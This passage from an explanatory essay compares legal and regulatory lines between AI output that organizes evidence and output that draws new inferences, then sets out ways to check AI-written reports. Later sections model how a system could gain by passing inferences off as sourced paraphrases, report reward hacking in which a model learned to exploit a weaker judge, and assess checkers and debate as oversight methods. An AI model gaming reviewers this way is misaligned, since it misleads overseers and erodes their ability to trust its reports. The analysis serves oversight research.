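Rule 107 may be the easiest way for an unnoticed inference to reach the courtroom. Feigenson and Carney, in an article that the agenda book quotes, expect courts to permit many AI-made charts as illustrative aids, because permission depends on the chart, not the process that produced it. If an AI system draws an arrow from Rao's visit to the loss of the laptop, the judge has to notice that the arrow adds an inference.

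### The gap that Rule 707 would have filled

Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses, but it doesn't clearly apply if a police officer who knows nothing about face recognition testifies that a program matched the suspect's face. The officer can describe running the program, and jurors may treat its result as an expert's opinion.

Other rules offer limited protection. A party must authenticate its evidence by showing that it is what the party claims, but the standard of proof is low. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude evidence that is more prejudicial than useful, but courts generally assume the evidence is true when judging its usefulness.

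Daniel Capra, the law professor who advises the committee as its reporter, cites a mail theft case in which a woman used an Apple AirTag to track an envelope to the defendant's home. She couldn't explain how the device worked, but she had tested one by posting it to her brother. An appeals court accepted this. Her test was a sensible check on a location tracker, but one success would be weak evidence that a face-recognition program was reliable.

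In response, the committee proposed Rule 707. It would apply the four requirements of Rule 702 to machine-generated evidence that is offered without an expert and would count as expert opinion if it came from a person. The proposal exempted "simple scientific instruments," such as thermometers.

This test differs from asking whether a statement needs a premise that the sources don't supply. Anyone can calculate the 38 minutes that Rao's badge spent in the lab, so Rule 707 would not have applied to that figure. But jurors also need no special training to infer from the badge that Rao was there, so the rule might not have covered an AI system's claim that "Rao was in the lab", even though that claim is a new inference. The rule would almost certainly have covered a claim that the face in some footage was Rao's.

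### Why the proposal stalled

The Advisory Committee counted 59 comments on the rule. Three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. The main objections concerned its scope, the need for experts, the choice of Rule 702 as a standard, and the timing.

Many lawyers feared that "machine-generated" would cover emails and dashcam videos. Capra replied that the rule applied only to output equivalent to expert testimony and so excluded routine compilations of data. His reply answers most of the complaint, but the wording clearly needed work because so many readers misunderstood it.

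Some commenters suggested drawing the line elsewhere. The Marsh Law Firm argued that the test should be whether a device "measures or infers," and the New York City Bar Association wanted the rule to refer to "inferential evidence." Either test would be closer to the distinction between rearranging evidence and drawing new inferences from it, but measurement often involves inference too. A breath-alcohol machine, for instance, estimates the alcohol in someone's blood from the alcohol in their breath.

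The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) supported a proposed rule on AI output but thought only an expert could show that an AI tool was reliable. Other critics thought the proposal would let parties avoid calling an expert. Capra considered this a misreading, since parties could already offer AI output without an expert, and the rule, which he compared to a road sign that says "Go Back," would have made that harder.

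The Center for Democracy and Technology objected that what makes an AI system reliable, such as representative training data, differs from what makes a person's opinion reliable. Capra answered that judges already apply Rule 702 to AI when experts rely on it, and that a second standard would be confusing. With two standards, the same program could pass when an expert used it and fail when no expert did, or the reverse.

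The Department of Justice called the rule premature and existing rules adequate. The federal public defender who testified disagreed, because police witnesses already present the output of tools they can't explain. Among commenters who addressed timing, 24 wanted a rule now and 12 preferred to wait. Criminal lawyers were more likely to have seen the problem than civil lawyers, so part of this disagreement may reflect their different work.

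In May 2026 the committee took no action on the rule and decided to study a new draft. According to the chair's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), the draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of machines in general. It ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system produced reliable evidence, but allows other proof in exceptional circumstances. It also requires reasonable notice to the other side.

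The draft defines AI as a system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people set. It is unclear how well this definition fits a summary of a door log. The summary contains no predictions, although a language model writes it by predicting words. Capra expects courts to face AI summaries of voluminous evidence soon, so judges may have to decide whether such a summary falls under Rule 1006, the new rule or both.

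According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee that oversees all the federal rules also declined to act in June and sent the proposal back for further study. *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (Overley, 2026) reports that the advisers were also considering a survey of nearly 1,000 judges. They scheduled a symposium for October on whether the rule and another on deepfakes were needed. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, Lawyers for Civil Justice asked the symposium to consider how anyone could test AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as moving toward shelving the project. The gap therefore remains in late 2026, and no replacement is close to taking effect.

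### Treating an AI system's statement as hearsay

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, proposes another way to close this gap. As Solum reports in *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), Bellin points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. If a colleague had made the identification, repeating it in court to prove who committed the crime would normally be hearsay. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, so that courts would exclude them unless an exception applied.

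This approach uses rules that judges know well. Judges also would not have to decide whether a statement is equivalent to expert opinion, so the rules would cover "Rao was in the lab" as well as a face match. But Furman's report points out that the usual remedy for hearsay is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process that way. A lawyer could question a chatbot, but its answers might not explain how it produced the original statement.

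The proposal would also cover AI statements that only rearrange evidence, such as a report that badge 114 entered at 21:02. Whether such a statement was admitted would depend on the exceptions. The exception for routine business records probably wouldn't cover an account generated for a lawsuit. The simplest way to prove the entry time would be to offer the door log instead.

### Information, assumptions and judgements in intelligence

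Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires American intelligence analysts to distinguish, within a single report, the underlying intelligence information from their own assumptions and judgements. An assumption is a supposition that frames or supports an argument, and a judgement is a conclusion drawn from the information, analysis and assumptions.

For the badge file, an analyst following the directive could write:

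- **Information:** The door log shows badge 114 entering at 21:02 and leaving at 21:40, and the staff list assigns it to Rao.
- **Assumption:** Rao was carrying the badge.
- **Judgement:** Rao was very likely in the lab.

Analysts must state an assumption openly when an argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in the information. They must also explain how their judgement would change if the assumption were wrong. In this case, the records would no longer show that Rao was in the lab.

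The report must describe the quality and credibility of its sources, including anything that might make them unreliable. For judgements, it must explain the uncertainty and consider alternatives. The directive gives probability terms numerical ranges, such as 55–80% for "likely" and 80–95% for "very likely". An analyst who wrote "very likely" above would therefore need a reason to think that people at this laboratory carry their own badges at least 80% of the time.

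The directive doesn't specify how to classify the 38-minute difference. Subtraction is a kind of analysis, but calling the result a judgement would suggest doubt when there is almost none. In practice, an analyst could give both times and the difference together, and readers would understand.

AI creates a more serious problem when it prepares the material that analysts start from. Like an agent in a deep research system, an analyst could copy "Rao was in the lab" from AI-written notes into a report as underlying information. The report would then appear to follow the directive, even though its information contained an assumption no analyst had made or examined. To prevent this, the analyst would have to treat the notes as somebody else's analysis and check them against the original records.

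The directive's safeguards also differ from a court's. Agencies train analysts in the standards and review samples of their reports, but no judge decides in advance whether a reader may see a particular judgement, so an unlabelled assumption can reach a policymaker before anyone checks it.

### Software that displays, interprets or advises

The distinction between organizing and interpreting data partly determines whether the U.S. Food and Drug Administration regulates software as a medical device. Section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2016, excludes software that only transfers, stores, converts or displays laboratory results and other device data. The exclusion doesn't apply if the maker intends the software to interpret or analyse the data. For example, a program that shows a doctor a patient's blood sugar readings can stay outside device regulation,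 but one that analyses them and reports diabetes generally can't use this exclusion.

But interpretation doesn't always make software a device. The same section has a separate exclusion for decision support, which the FDA explains in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, a guidance document that it revised in January 2026. The software must meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from devices that record signals.
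2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health care professional, not to the patient.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

A program could combine a patient's recorded allergies and test results with a published guideline to recommend changing a drug. That recommendation may well be a new inference, but under these criteria the program can still fall outside device regulation if the doctor can see the records, the guideline and the reasoning that connects them. Software that analyses a scan fails the first criterion, even if it shows the basis for its output clearly.

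Software that remains a device may need FDA clearance or approval before sale, depending on its risk, and its maker must meet requirements such as quality controls. Software that meets all four criteria needs no FDA review as a device. The FDA can choose not to enforce the device requirements for some low-risk products. Under its 2026 guidance, it also does this for some software that gives a doctor only one recommendation, if only one would be clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

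For the fourth criterion, the guidance recommends telling the professional what the software is for, what information it used, and how well it performed in validation, and explaining its method in plain language. The software should also make clear if relevant patient information is missing. A rule-based program can display the exact rule behind its recommendation, while a language model can display sources and an explanation, though it may have produced both after reaching the answer. The professional can still use them to judge whether the recommendation is sound, as the criterion requires.

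The guidance also addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated suggestions. It is stricter about urgent decisions, partly because the doctor may not have time to review the basis for a suggestion. Whether the doctor can review that basis therefore depends on the circumstances as well as on what the software displays.

### Preparatory tasks under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act lists uses of AI that it treats as high-risk, including some in employment, policing and the courts. Article 6(3) exempts a system on this list if it doesn't pose a significant risk of harm, including by materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The system must also fit at least one of four descriptions:

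- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The narrow procedural tasks listed in the Act's introductory recitals include turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents and finding duplicate applications. The recitals also list indexing, searching, translating and linking data to other sources as tasks that can be preparatory. Matching the door log with the staff list seems to be a preparatory task.

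However, a system on the high-risk list can't use the exemption if it profiles people, which means processing personal data automatically to evaluate things such as their behaviour, reliability or movements. If an employer's system rated how suspicious each employee's visits to the lab were, it would probably be profiling the employees. A system can profile people even if it only combines accurate records. Under the compilation rule for classified information, harmless items can likewise become sensitive when combined.

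A company that claims the exemption must document its assessment before putting the system on the market and give the documentation to the authorities if they ask. High-risk systems must meet many more requirements, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. These duties were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

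The maker of a system that condenses a personnel file before a disciplinary hearing can accurately describe the task as preparatory. But even if the system makes no recommendation, its summary could determine the result by leaving out, for example, that a second badge was used to enter the lab on the night in question. The system must also not materially influence the decision, which is a harder requirement to meet. Whether the system meets it depends on whether the people at the hearing also read the file.

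### Where the four lines fall

| Regime | Treated as organizing | Treated as interpreting | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal courts | Summaries of voluminous records, if the other side can examine the originals | Expert opinions, if they pass the reliability test | Whether the statement reports the records' content or requires expertise |
| US intelligence | Underlying information, with a description of its sources | Assumptions and judgements, with their uncertainty explained | Whether the analyst added something to the information |
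| US device law | Storage and display, outside device regulation | Analysis of device data, usually regulated | The software's intended use, with an exclusion for reviewable advice to professionals |
| EU AI Act | Narrow procedural and preparatory tasks, exempt from high-risk duties | Listed uses that influence decisions or profile people, subject to high-risk duties | The system's purpose and effect on people |

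Directive 203 comes closest to separating rearranged evidence from new inferences, because it applies to individual statements and requires analysts to disclose the premises they add. The FDA and the EU mostly classify software by its intended use, which is practical because a regulator can't inspect every sentence a product will write. But a general language model can display a test result in one sentence and interpret it in the next, so readers can learn little about either sentence from the product's classification.

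Court rules only partly separate organizing evidence from interpreting it. A judge can admit one table from an AI system and exclude another, but Rule 702 covers only inferences that require expertise, and many don't. That limit makes sense when jurors draw the ordinary inferences themselves, as is their job. It works less well if an AI system has already drawn an inference and the jury mistakes it for part of the record.

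The regimes also protect against different harms. The FDA is mainly concerned with whether a doctor will rely on bad advice, while the EU also considers people's rights. An accurate ranking of employees by how often they visited the lab at night could count as profiling under EU law even if it misleads no one about the evidence.

### When the basis is thousands of pages

Rule 1006 and the FDA's fourth criterion both depend on someone being able to review the basis for what they are told. Rule 1006 was written for records too long to examine in court, so it can work even when the records are very long. The other side usually has weeks or months, can hire people to search the originals, and has a strong motive to find a mistake. A doctor with ten minutes for a patient has none of these advantages, even if the screen links to every page.

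Suppose an AI system summarizes a medical history of 3,000 pages. At one minute a page, reading it would take 50 hours. If five pages contain information that would change the recommendation and the doctor reads 100 pages at random, the chance of seeing at least one of the five is only about

1 − (1 − 100/3,000)⁵ ≈ 0.16

Links to particular passages would make some checks much faster. The doctor could confirm that a patient had an allergic reaction to penicillin in 2019 by opening one page. But to confirm "no other drug allergies recorded", the doctor would have to check all 3,000 pages.

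More time or a good search program could settle whether a 3,000-page record mentions another allergy, but not whether an unexplained rash was an allergic reaction if the doctors at the time never investigated it. In principle, the two statements therefore still differ in whether a doctor can review their basis. But that test no longer separates software a doctor can supervise from software the doctor has to trust, because in a record this long the doctor has to take many statements of both kinds on trust.

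A regulator could make the criterion more realistic by having the software's maker test it. The maker could insert known errors and omissions into summaries, give them to doctors with the full records and the usual amount of time, and measure how many the doctors catch. If doctors caught nearly all the wrong dates but few of the missing allergies, the software would have a reviewable basis for its dates but not for its claims that something was absent.

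## Matching the check to the kind of statement

A doctor with ten minutes can't check every line of a summary of a 3,000-page file, and most reviewers are in a similar position. They can use their time better if they know which statements a program can verify and which need evidence from outside the file.

### A procedure for one report

A full check of an AI-written report could run as follows:

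1. Split the report into single statements, keeping words such as "only" and "because," which can add a claim.
2. Label each statement as a quotation, calculation, paraphrase or new inference. Treat a statement without a label as a new inference.
3. Give each statement the check that matches its label.
4. Take a random sample of the statements that passed as sourced, and have a person look for premises that the sources don't supply.
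5. Correct, reword or remove whatever fails, and mark any new inference that nobody has had time to check.

| Label | Check | Who does it | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | Match the words and show the text around them | A program, with a person reading the context | Correct or delete it |
| Calculation | Repeat the operation on the original records | A program | Correct the figure |
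| Paraphrase | Read it against the source passages | A model or a careful reader | Reword it, or relabel it as a new inference |
| New inference | Look for outside evidence, or use new data, an experiment, a proof or expert judgement | Someone who knows the subject | Weaken or remove it |

Treating unlabelled statements as new inferences is only a precaution, since many of them will be true. In tests of the receipt system that Basu built for AI agents, 71.2% of the claims with no evidence behind them were correct. But the opposite default would let a system avoid the more demanding check by leaving off its labels.

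How a system should respond when an answer fails a check can depend on the stakes. Basu suggests that an agent handling financial trades should block any answer that contradicts its records, while a general assistant could deliver it with a warning.

The procedure can't find omissions, such as badge 127's visit at 03:15, so somebody still has to read the file itself.

### Ten statements that take most of the time

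Suppose the report on the missing laptop now has 100 statements. Checking a quotation takes 0.1 minutes with a program and a quick glance, checking a paraphrase takes a reader two minutes, and checking a new inference takes an expert an hour. The table compares using these different checks with giving every statement the same two-minute check against its source.

| Kind of statement | Number | Minutes each | Matched checks | Two minutes for everything |
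|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | 60 | 0.1 | 6 | 120 |
| Paraphrase | 30 | 2 | 60 | 60 |
| New inference | 10 | 60 | 600 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | | 666 | 200 |

The uniform check takes less than a third of the time, but it spends 120 minutes on quotations that need only six minutes, and 20 minutes comparing the new inferences with sources that can't settle them. A careful reader would find no record that Rao took the laptop, but still wouldn't know whether Rao took it. If the ten inferences were as reliable as Kosmos's synthesis statements, 58% of which experts supported, about four would be wrong, and the uniform check couldn't identify them.

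A reviewer with only 200 minutes can still do better by matching each check to the kind of statement. Checking all 90 rearrangements takes 66 minutes, which leaves time for an expert to examine two of the ten inferences. The reviewer should pick the two that matter most to the decision and mark the other eight as unchecked.

The times are invented, and real ones could be longer. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people used software to help them check claims in data-driven articles. They reached six verdicts in an average session of 24.3 minutes, or about four minutes per verdict. Even looking up a number can be slow. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), the records behind a paper by an AI research agent can contain thousands of results, and the same value can appear for many different quantities. The hard part is finding out which result a number in the paper refers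 to.

### When the labeller misses an inference

If the labeller mistakes two of the ten inferences for paraphrases, each gets two minutes of checking instead of an hour. The total falls from 666 minutes to 550, so these mistakes make the process look more efficient.

The expected number of new inferences that pass as sourced is

hidden = *n* × *m* × *q*

where *n* is the number of new inferences, *m* is the share that the labeller misses, and *q* is the share of those that the source check then approves. With *n* = 10, *m* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.23, roughly the rate at which Hobbs and Hinson's checker passed unsupported statements, the result is 0.46, or about one in every two reports. The true figure is probably higher, because an inference that looks enough like a paraphrase to fool the labeller may well fool the checker too. If the checker approved every one it received, two would pass in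 each report.

The labeller could also miss more than 20%. In Zhu and colleagues' test, GPT-4o mislabelled 46% of inferences as compression. At that rate, the labeller would miss four or five of the ten, though their category of inference is broader and GPT-4o is an old model.

Sampling works better if it concentrates on the paraphrases. With two hidden inferences among the 92 statements labelled as sourced, a random sample of ten has only a 21% chance of including at least one. But an inference in the system's own words can't pass as an exact quotation, so both must be among the 32 statements labelled as paraphrases. A sample of ten from those has a chance of

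1 − (22/32 × 21/31) ≈ 0.53

A labeller can also mistake a paraphrase for an inference, which adds 58 minutes of checking each time. An organization short of experts will be tempted to set its labeller to call fewer statements inferences, but the labeller will then miss more of the real ones.

### Why hiding an inference can pay

Lighter checks for sourced statements create an incentive to make inferences look sourced. Suppose a system earns one point for each statement that reviewers approve, and an openly labelled inference has a probability *h* of surviving expert review. If the system presents the inference as a paraphrase, it escapes the expert with probability *p* and earns the point. Otherwise a reviewer relabels it and sends it to the expert anyway. The expected score is

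*p* + (1 − *p*)*h*

which is higher than *h* whenever the system has any chance of escaping and the expert might reject the inference. Hiding therefore pays even if reviewers catch almost every attempt. To remove the advantage, each caught attempt has to cost the system a penalty *k* of more than

*p*(1 − *h*) / (1 − *p*)

With *h* = 0.58, the penalty has to exceed about 0.1 points if *p* is 0.2, and about 0.36 if *p* rises to 0.46. But a system could avoid a large penalty by labelling everything as an inference, which would leave the experts with 100 hours of work.

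A system can mislead people without intending to if training makes the kind of wording that wins approval more common. Ordinary users seem to approve of citations without checking them. *Search Arena* (2025) analyses people's choices between answers from AI search systems. Supporting citations made people more likely to prefer an answer (coefficient 0.29), but irrelevant citations had almost the same effect (0.27). Some of the irrelevant citations accompanied inferences that departed subtly from the source.

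Experts may be harder to impress with citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 choices that researchers made between pairs of answers to scientific questions. These researchers preferred answers that drew on a wider variety of sources but had fewer citations overall. In a second, much smaller set, experts marked down answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. These results are encouraging, but the study didn't measure whether the sources supported the claims, so it doesn't show that the experts would have noticed a hidden inference.

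Developers can also train models directly on citation preferences. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) does this with 6,000 sentences labelled by whether people thought they should have a citation. Such training could help a model put citations where readers want them, but it doesn't reward the model for choosing a source that supports the sentence.

Mathematics provides a clear example of training on approval going wrong, because researchers can check whether the approved answers are correct. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to write solutions that a weaker model, the judge, would accept. As training continued, the judge accepted more solutions while fewer of them were correct. The model had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking.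 Nobody appears to have run the same experiment with labels for sourced and inferred statements, so it is unknown how quickly a model would learn to hide its inferences.

### Labels from an independent checker

One remedy is to have a separate checker label the statements using the original sources, without seeing the writer's labels. A program then compares the two sets of labels, and a person reviews the disagreements. If the writer calls "Rao was in the lab" a paraphrase and the checker calls it an inference, the person reviews that statement and can track how often the writer mislabels inferences as paraphrases.

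The checker has to be independent of the writer in its evidence as well as its role. Rasheed and colleagues point out that AI reviewers often work from the same record of evidence as the writer, so they confirm that a report is consistent without noticing that an earlier step went wrong. A checker that received only the researcher's note about Rao would correctly call the final sentence a fair paraphrase of the note. A checker built on the writer's model may also share the writer's blind spots.

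People disagree about these labels and about which background premises to accept, so even a well-designed checker has no perfect standard to match. The organization therefore has to write down the common premises, such as whether a badge record counts as evidence that a person was present, before it can fairly penalize a system for mislabelling.

Separation also doesn't prevent reward hacking. The judge in the mathematics experiment was a separate model that stayed the same throughout, so the model in training had a fixed target. If developers reward a writer for getting its statements past a particular checker, the writer can learn which inferences that checker mistakes for paraphrases. A human-labeled sample that developers never use in training would show whether this is happening. Tool receipts wouldn't, because they don't show whether a sentence goes beyond what a search returned.

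### Supervising the steps of an argument

The ten new inferences are a small case of a larger problem called scalable oversight, which is how people can supervise AI systems whose work is hard for them to judge. One approach is to supervise each step of the reasoning instead of only the conclusion. An argument that Rao took the laptop might have these steps:

1. Badge 114 was in the lab from 21:02 to 21:40.
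2. Rao was carrying badge 114.
3. The laptop was in the lab at 21:02 and gone by 21:40.
4. Nobody else was in the lab during that time.
5. Therefore, Rao took the laptop.

A reviewer who sees only the conclusion has to judge the whole argument at once. A reviewer who also sees the steps can confirm the badge times from the door log, look for camera footage of Rao, and notice that the third step has no support because the inventory has no entry between 18:00 and 08:00. Each step is a statement, so the reviewer can label it and choose a check in the usual way.

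The same idea works in training. A system rewarded only for a correct conclusion can get full reward for a lucky guess or for two errors that cancel out. Rewarding each sound step discourages this, but somebody has to make five judgements instead of one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains a related method, iterated amplification, which answers a hard question by combining answers to easier ones.

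An argument can be weak even when each step is plausible. If the second, third and fourth steps each had a 90% chance of being true and were independent, the chance that all three were true would be only 73% (0.9³). The system may also have reached its conclusion because of something other than the written steps, such as an old complaint about Rao in the folder. And some judgements can't be broken into easier ones. For example, people who know Rao may have to judge how likely Rao was to lend somebody the badge.

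### Debates with verified quotations

Another approach is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. In the version most relevant to using separate checks, a program verifies the quotations, so the debaters can argue about what the evidence means but can't misquote it.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested this with human debaters, most from a university debating team. The debaters had read a science fiction story, and the judge had to answer a question about it without seeing the text. The debaters could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as exact. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no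 advantage.

A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters on similar questions. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Judge | No help | One AI adviser | Two AI debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Much of the benefit of debate seems to have come from the quotations. AI judges who saw only the debaters' arguments did worse than those who also saw quotations, and those who saw only quotations did best. Free argument evidently made the wrong answer easier to defend. When human judges got a debate wrong, it was usually because the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. In 14% of these cases, the right answer required a large inference beyond the text, which no quotation could settle.

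In these experiments, the debaters also knew something the judge didn't. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that debate beat a single assigned adviser on every kind of task. But AI judges that could read the source did at least as well without a debate. On mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. Debate may therefore be most useful for finding evidence. Two competing systems might help a doctor find the relevant passage in 3,000 pages, but an investigator with three short records needs little help with that.

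Newer experiments show more clearly when argument itself helps. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one model solve programming and logic problems, a critic agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker judge decide whether it was correct. The judge could see the whole problem. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions, and the judge mostly repeated the critic's opinion without checking it. More rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one good objection may be enough.

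Debate can help people too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), non-experts judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy among people who questioned a single AI adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%. These percentages are consistent with groups of only 92 and 80 people, so the nine-point gap between the final scores could be due to chance. The final score after debate is also not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several judges' answers, weighted by each judge's confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

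In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. An organization that wants to use an AI judge for debates should therefore first test that judge on questions with known answers.

Debate can also reduce the incentive to fool a judge. In the mathematics experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained the model to criticize solutions as well as write them. The judge remained reliable for much longer, and the best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. But without a word limit, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favoured longer text, so the researchers had to limit criticisms to 150 words.

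Most users still get one answer from one model, like the judges with a single adviser. An easy improvement would be to ask a second model for its best objection to each of the ten inferences in the laptop report, with quotations that a program verifies. The second model might object to "Rao was in the lab" by quoting a site rule that lets staff borrow badges. The expert would then know which premise to test, but would still not have the missing camera footage.

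### Passages help reviewers more than explanations

These procedures only work if reviewers look at the evidence. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate how much they trusted its answers. People checked citations in only 9.8% of the 1,976 answers that had them, and checking meant only moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address. They would presumably have read the cited page for even fewer answers.

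Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and five citations raised trust no more than one did. Some participants got random citations, taken from other people's questions. They trusted these answers less than answers with relevant citations, but the paper reports that even random citations raised trust compared with none. Among answers whose citations people had checked, however, random citations brought no more trust than no citations. People who checked also tended to give lower ratings, perhaps because they were already suspicious.

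People look at evidence more when judging it is their task. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), non-experts decided whether to rely on an AI system's verdicts about factual claims and could click to open the evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which includes the study as a chapter, reports that participants used the evidence in every version of the experiment. They used it less when the system also gave a written explanation, although they went back to it if the explanation seemed flawed. This is a sensible way to save time, but it gives little protection against wrong explanations that are convincing.

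*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of help. Participants checked details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science news articles. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched each detail, and a third had an explanation written by a language model. Paragraphs and explanations both made checking faster. People with the paragraphs judged about as accurately as those with the full article, while people with explanations accepted more of the wrong details.

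The comparison was somewhat unfair to explanations, because the prompt told the model to justify the answer it was given. An explanation that also had to give the best reason to doubt the answer might do better. The study also used only three short articles, and the researchers suspect that the full source is safer for complex answers. For a paraphrase, a good interface would therefore show the relevant passage first and keep the full document one click away. For a new inference, the interface should also show the premise that the passage doesn't supply, or the reviewer may take an accurate passage as proof of the inference.

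### One strict check for everything

A critic of separate checks could argue that every statement should have to follow from its sources. Nobody would then need to label statements, and a system would gain nothing by mislabelling them. A single strict rule is also easier to explain and audit. It may be the best choice for a medical record in which the doctor wants only what the patient said and what the tests showed.

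But applied to the laptop report, the rule would remove all ten inferences, including any answer to who took the laptop. Having an expert check every statement closely would avoid this, but at an hour each, 100 statements would take 100 hours.

The critic is right that labels are a weak basis for choosing checks, and a strict check can replace many of them. The reviewer could run the quotation check on all 100 statements, which would take ten minutes and pass 60. The two-minute source check on the other 40 would take 80 minutes and, if it worked perfectly, pass the 30 paraphrases. The remaining ten would go to the expert as possible new inferences. Including the expert's time, the total would be 690 minutes, only 24 more than with perfect labels. The writer also couldn't get a lighter check by choosing a different label.

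This arrangement relies on the source check to catch hidden inferences, but the best checkers still pass about 14% to 23% of unsupported statements, so sampling is still necessary. The writer's labels are still useful for testing the writer. If a system repeatedly labels statements as paraphrases and they fail the source check, reviewers have reason to check the rest of its work more closely.
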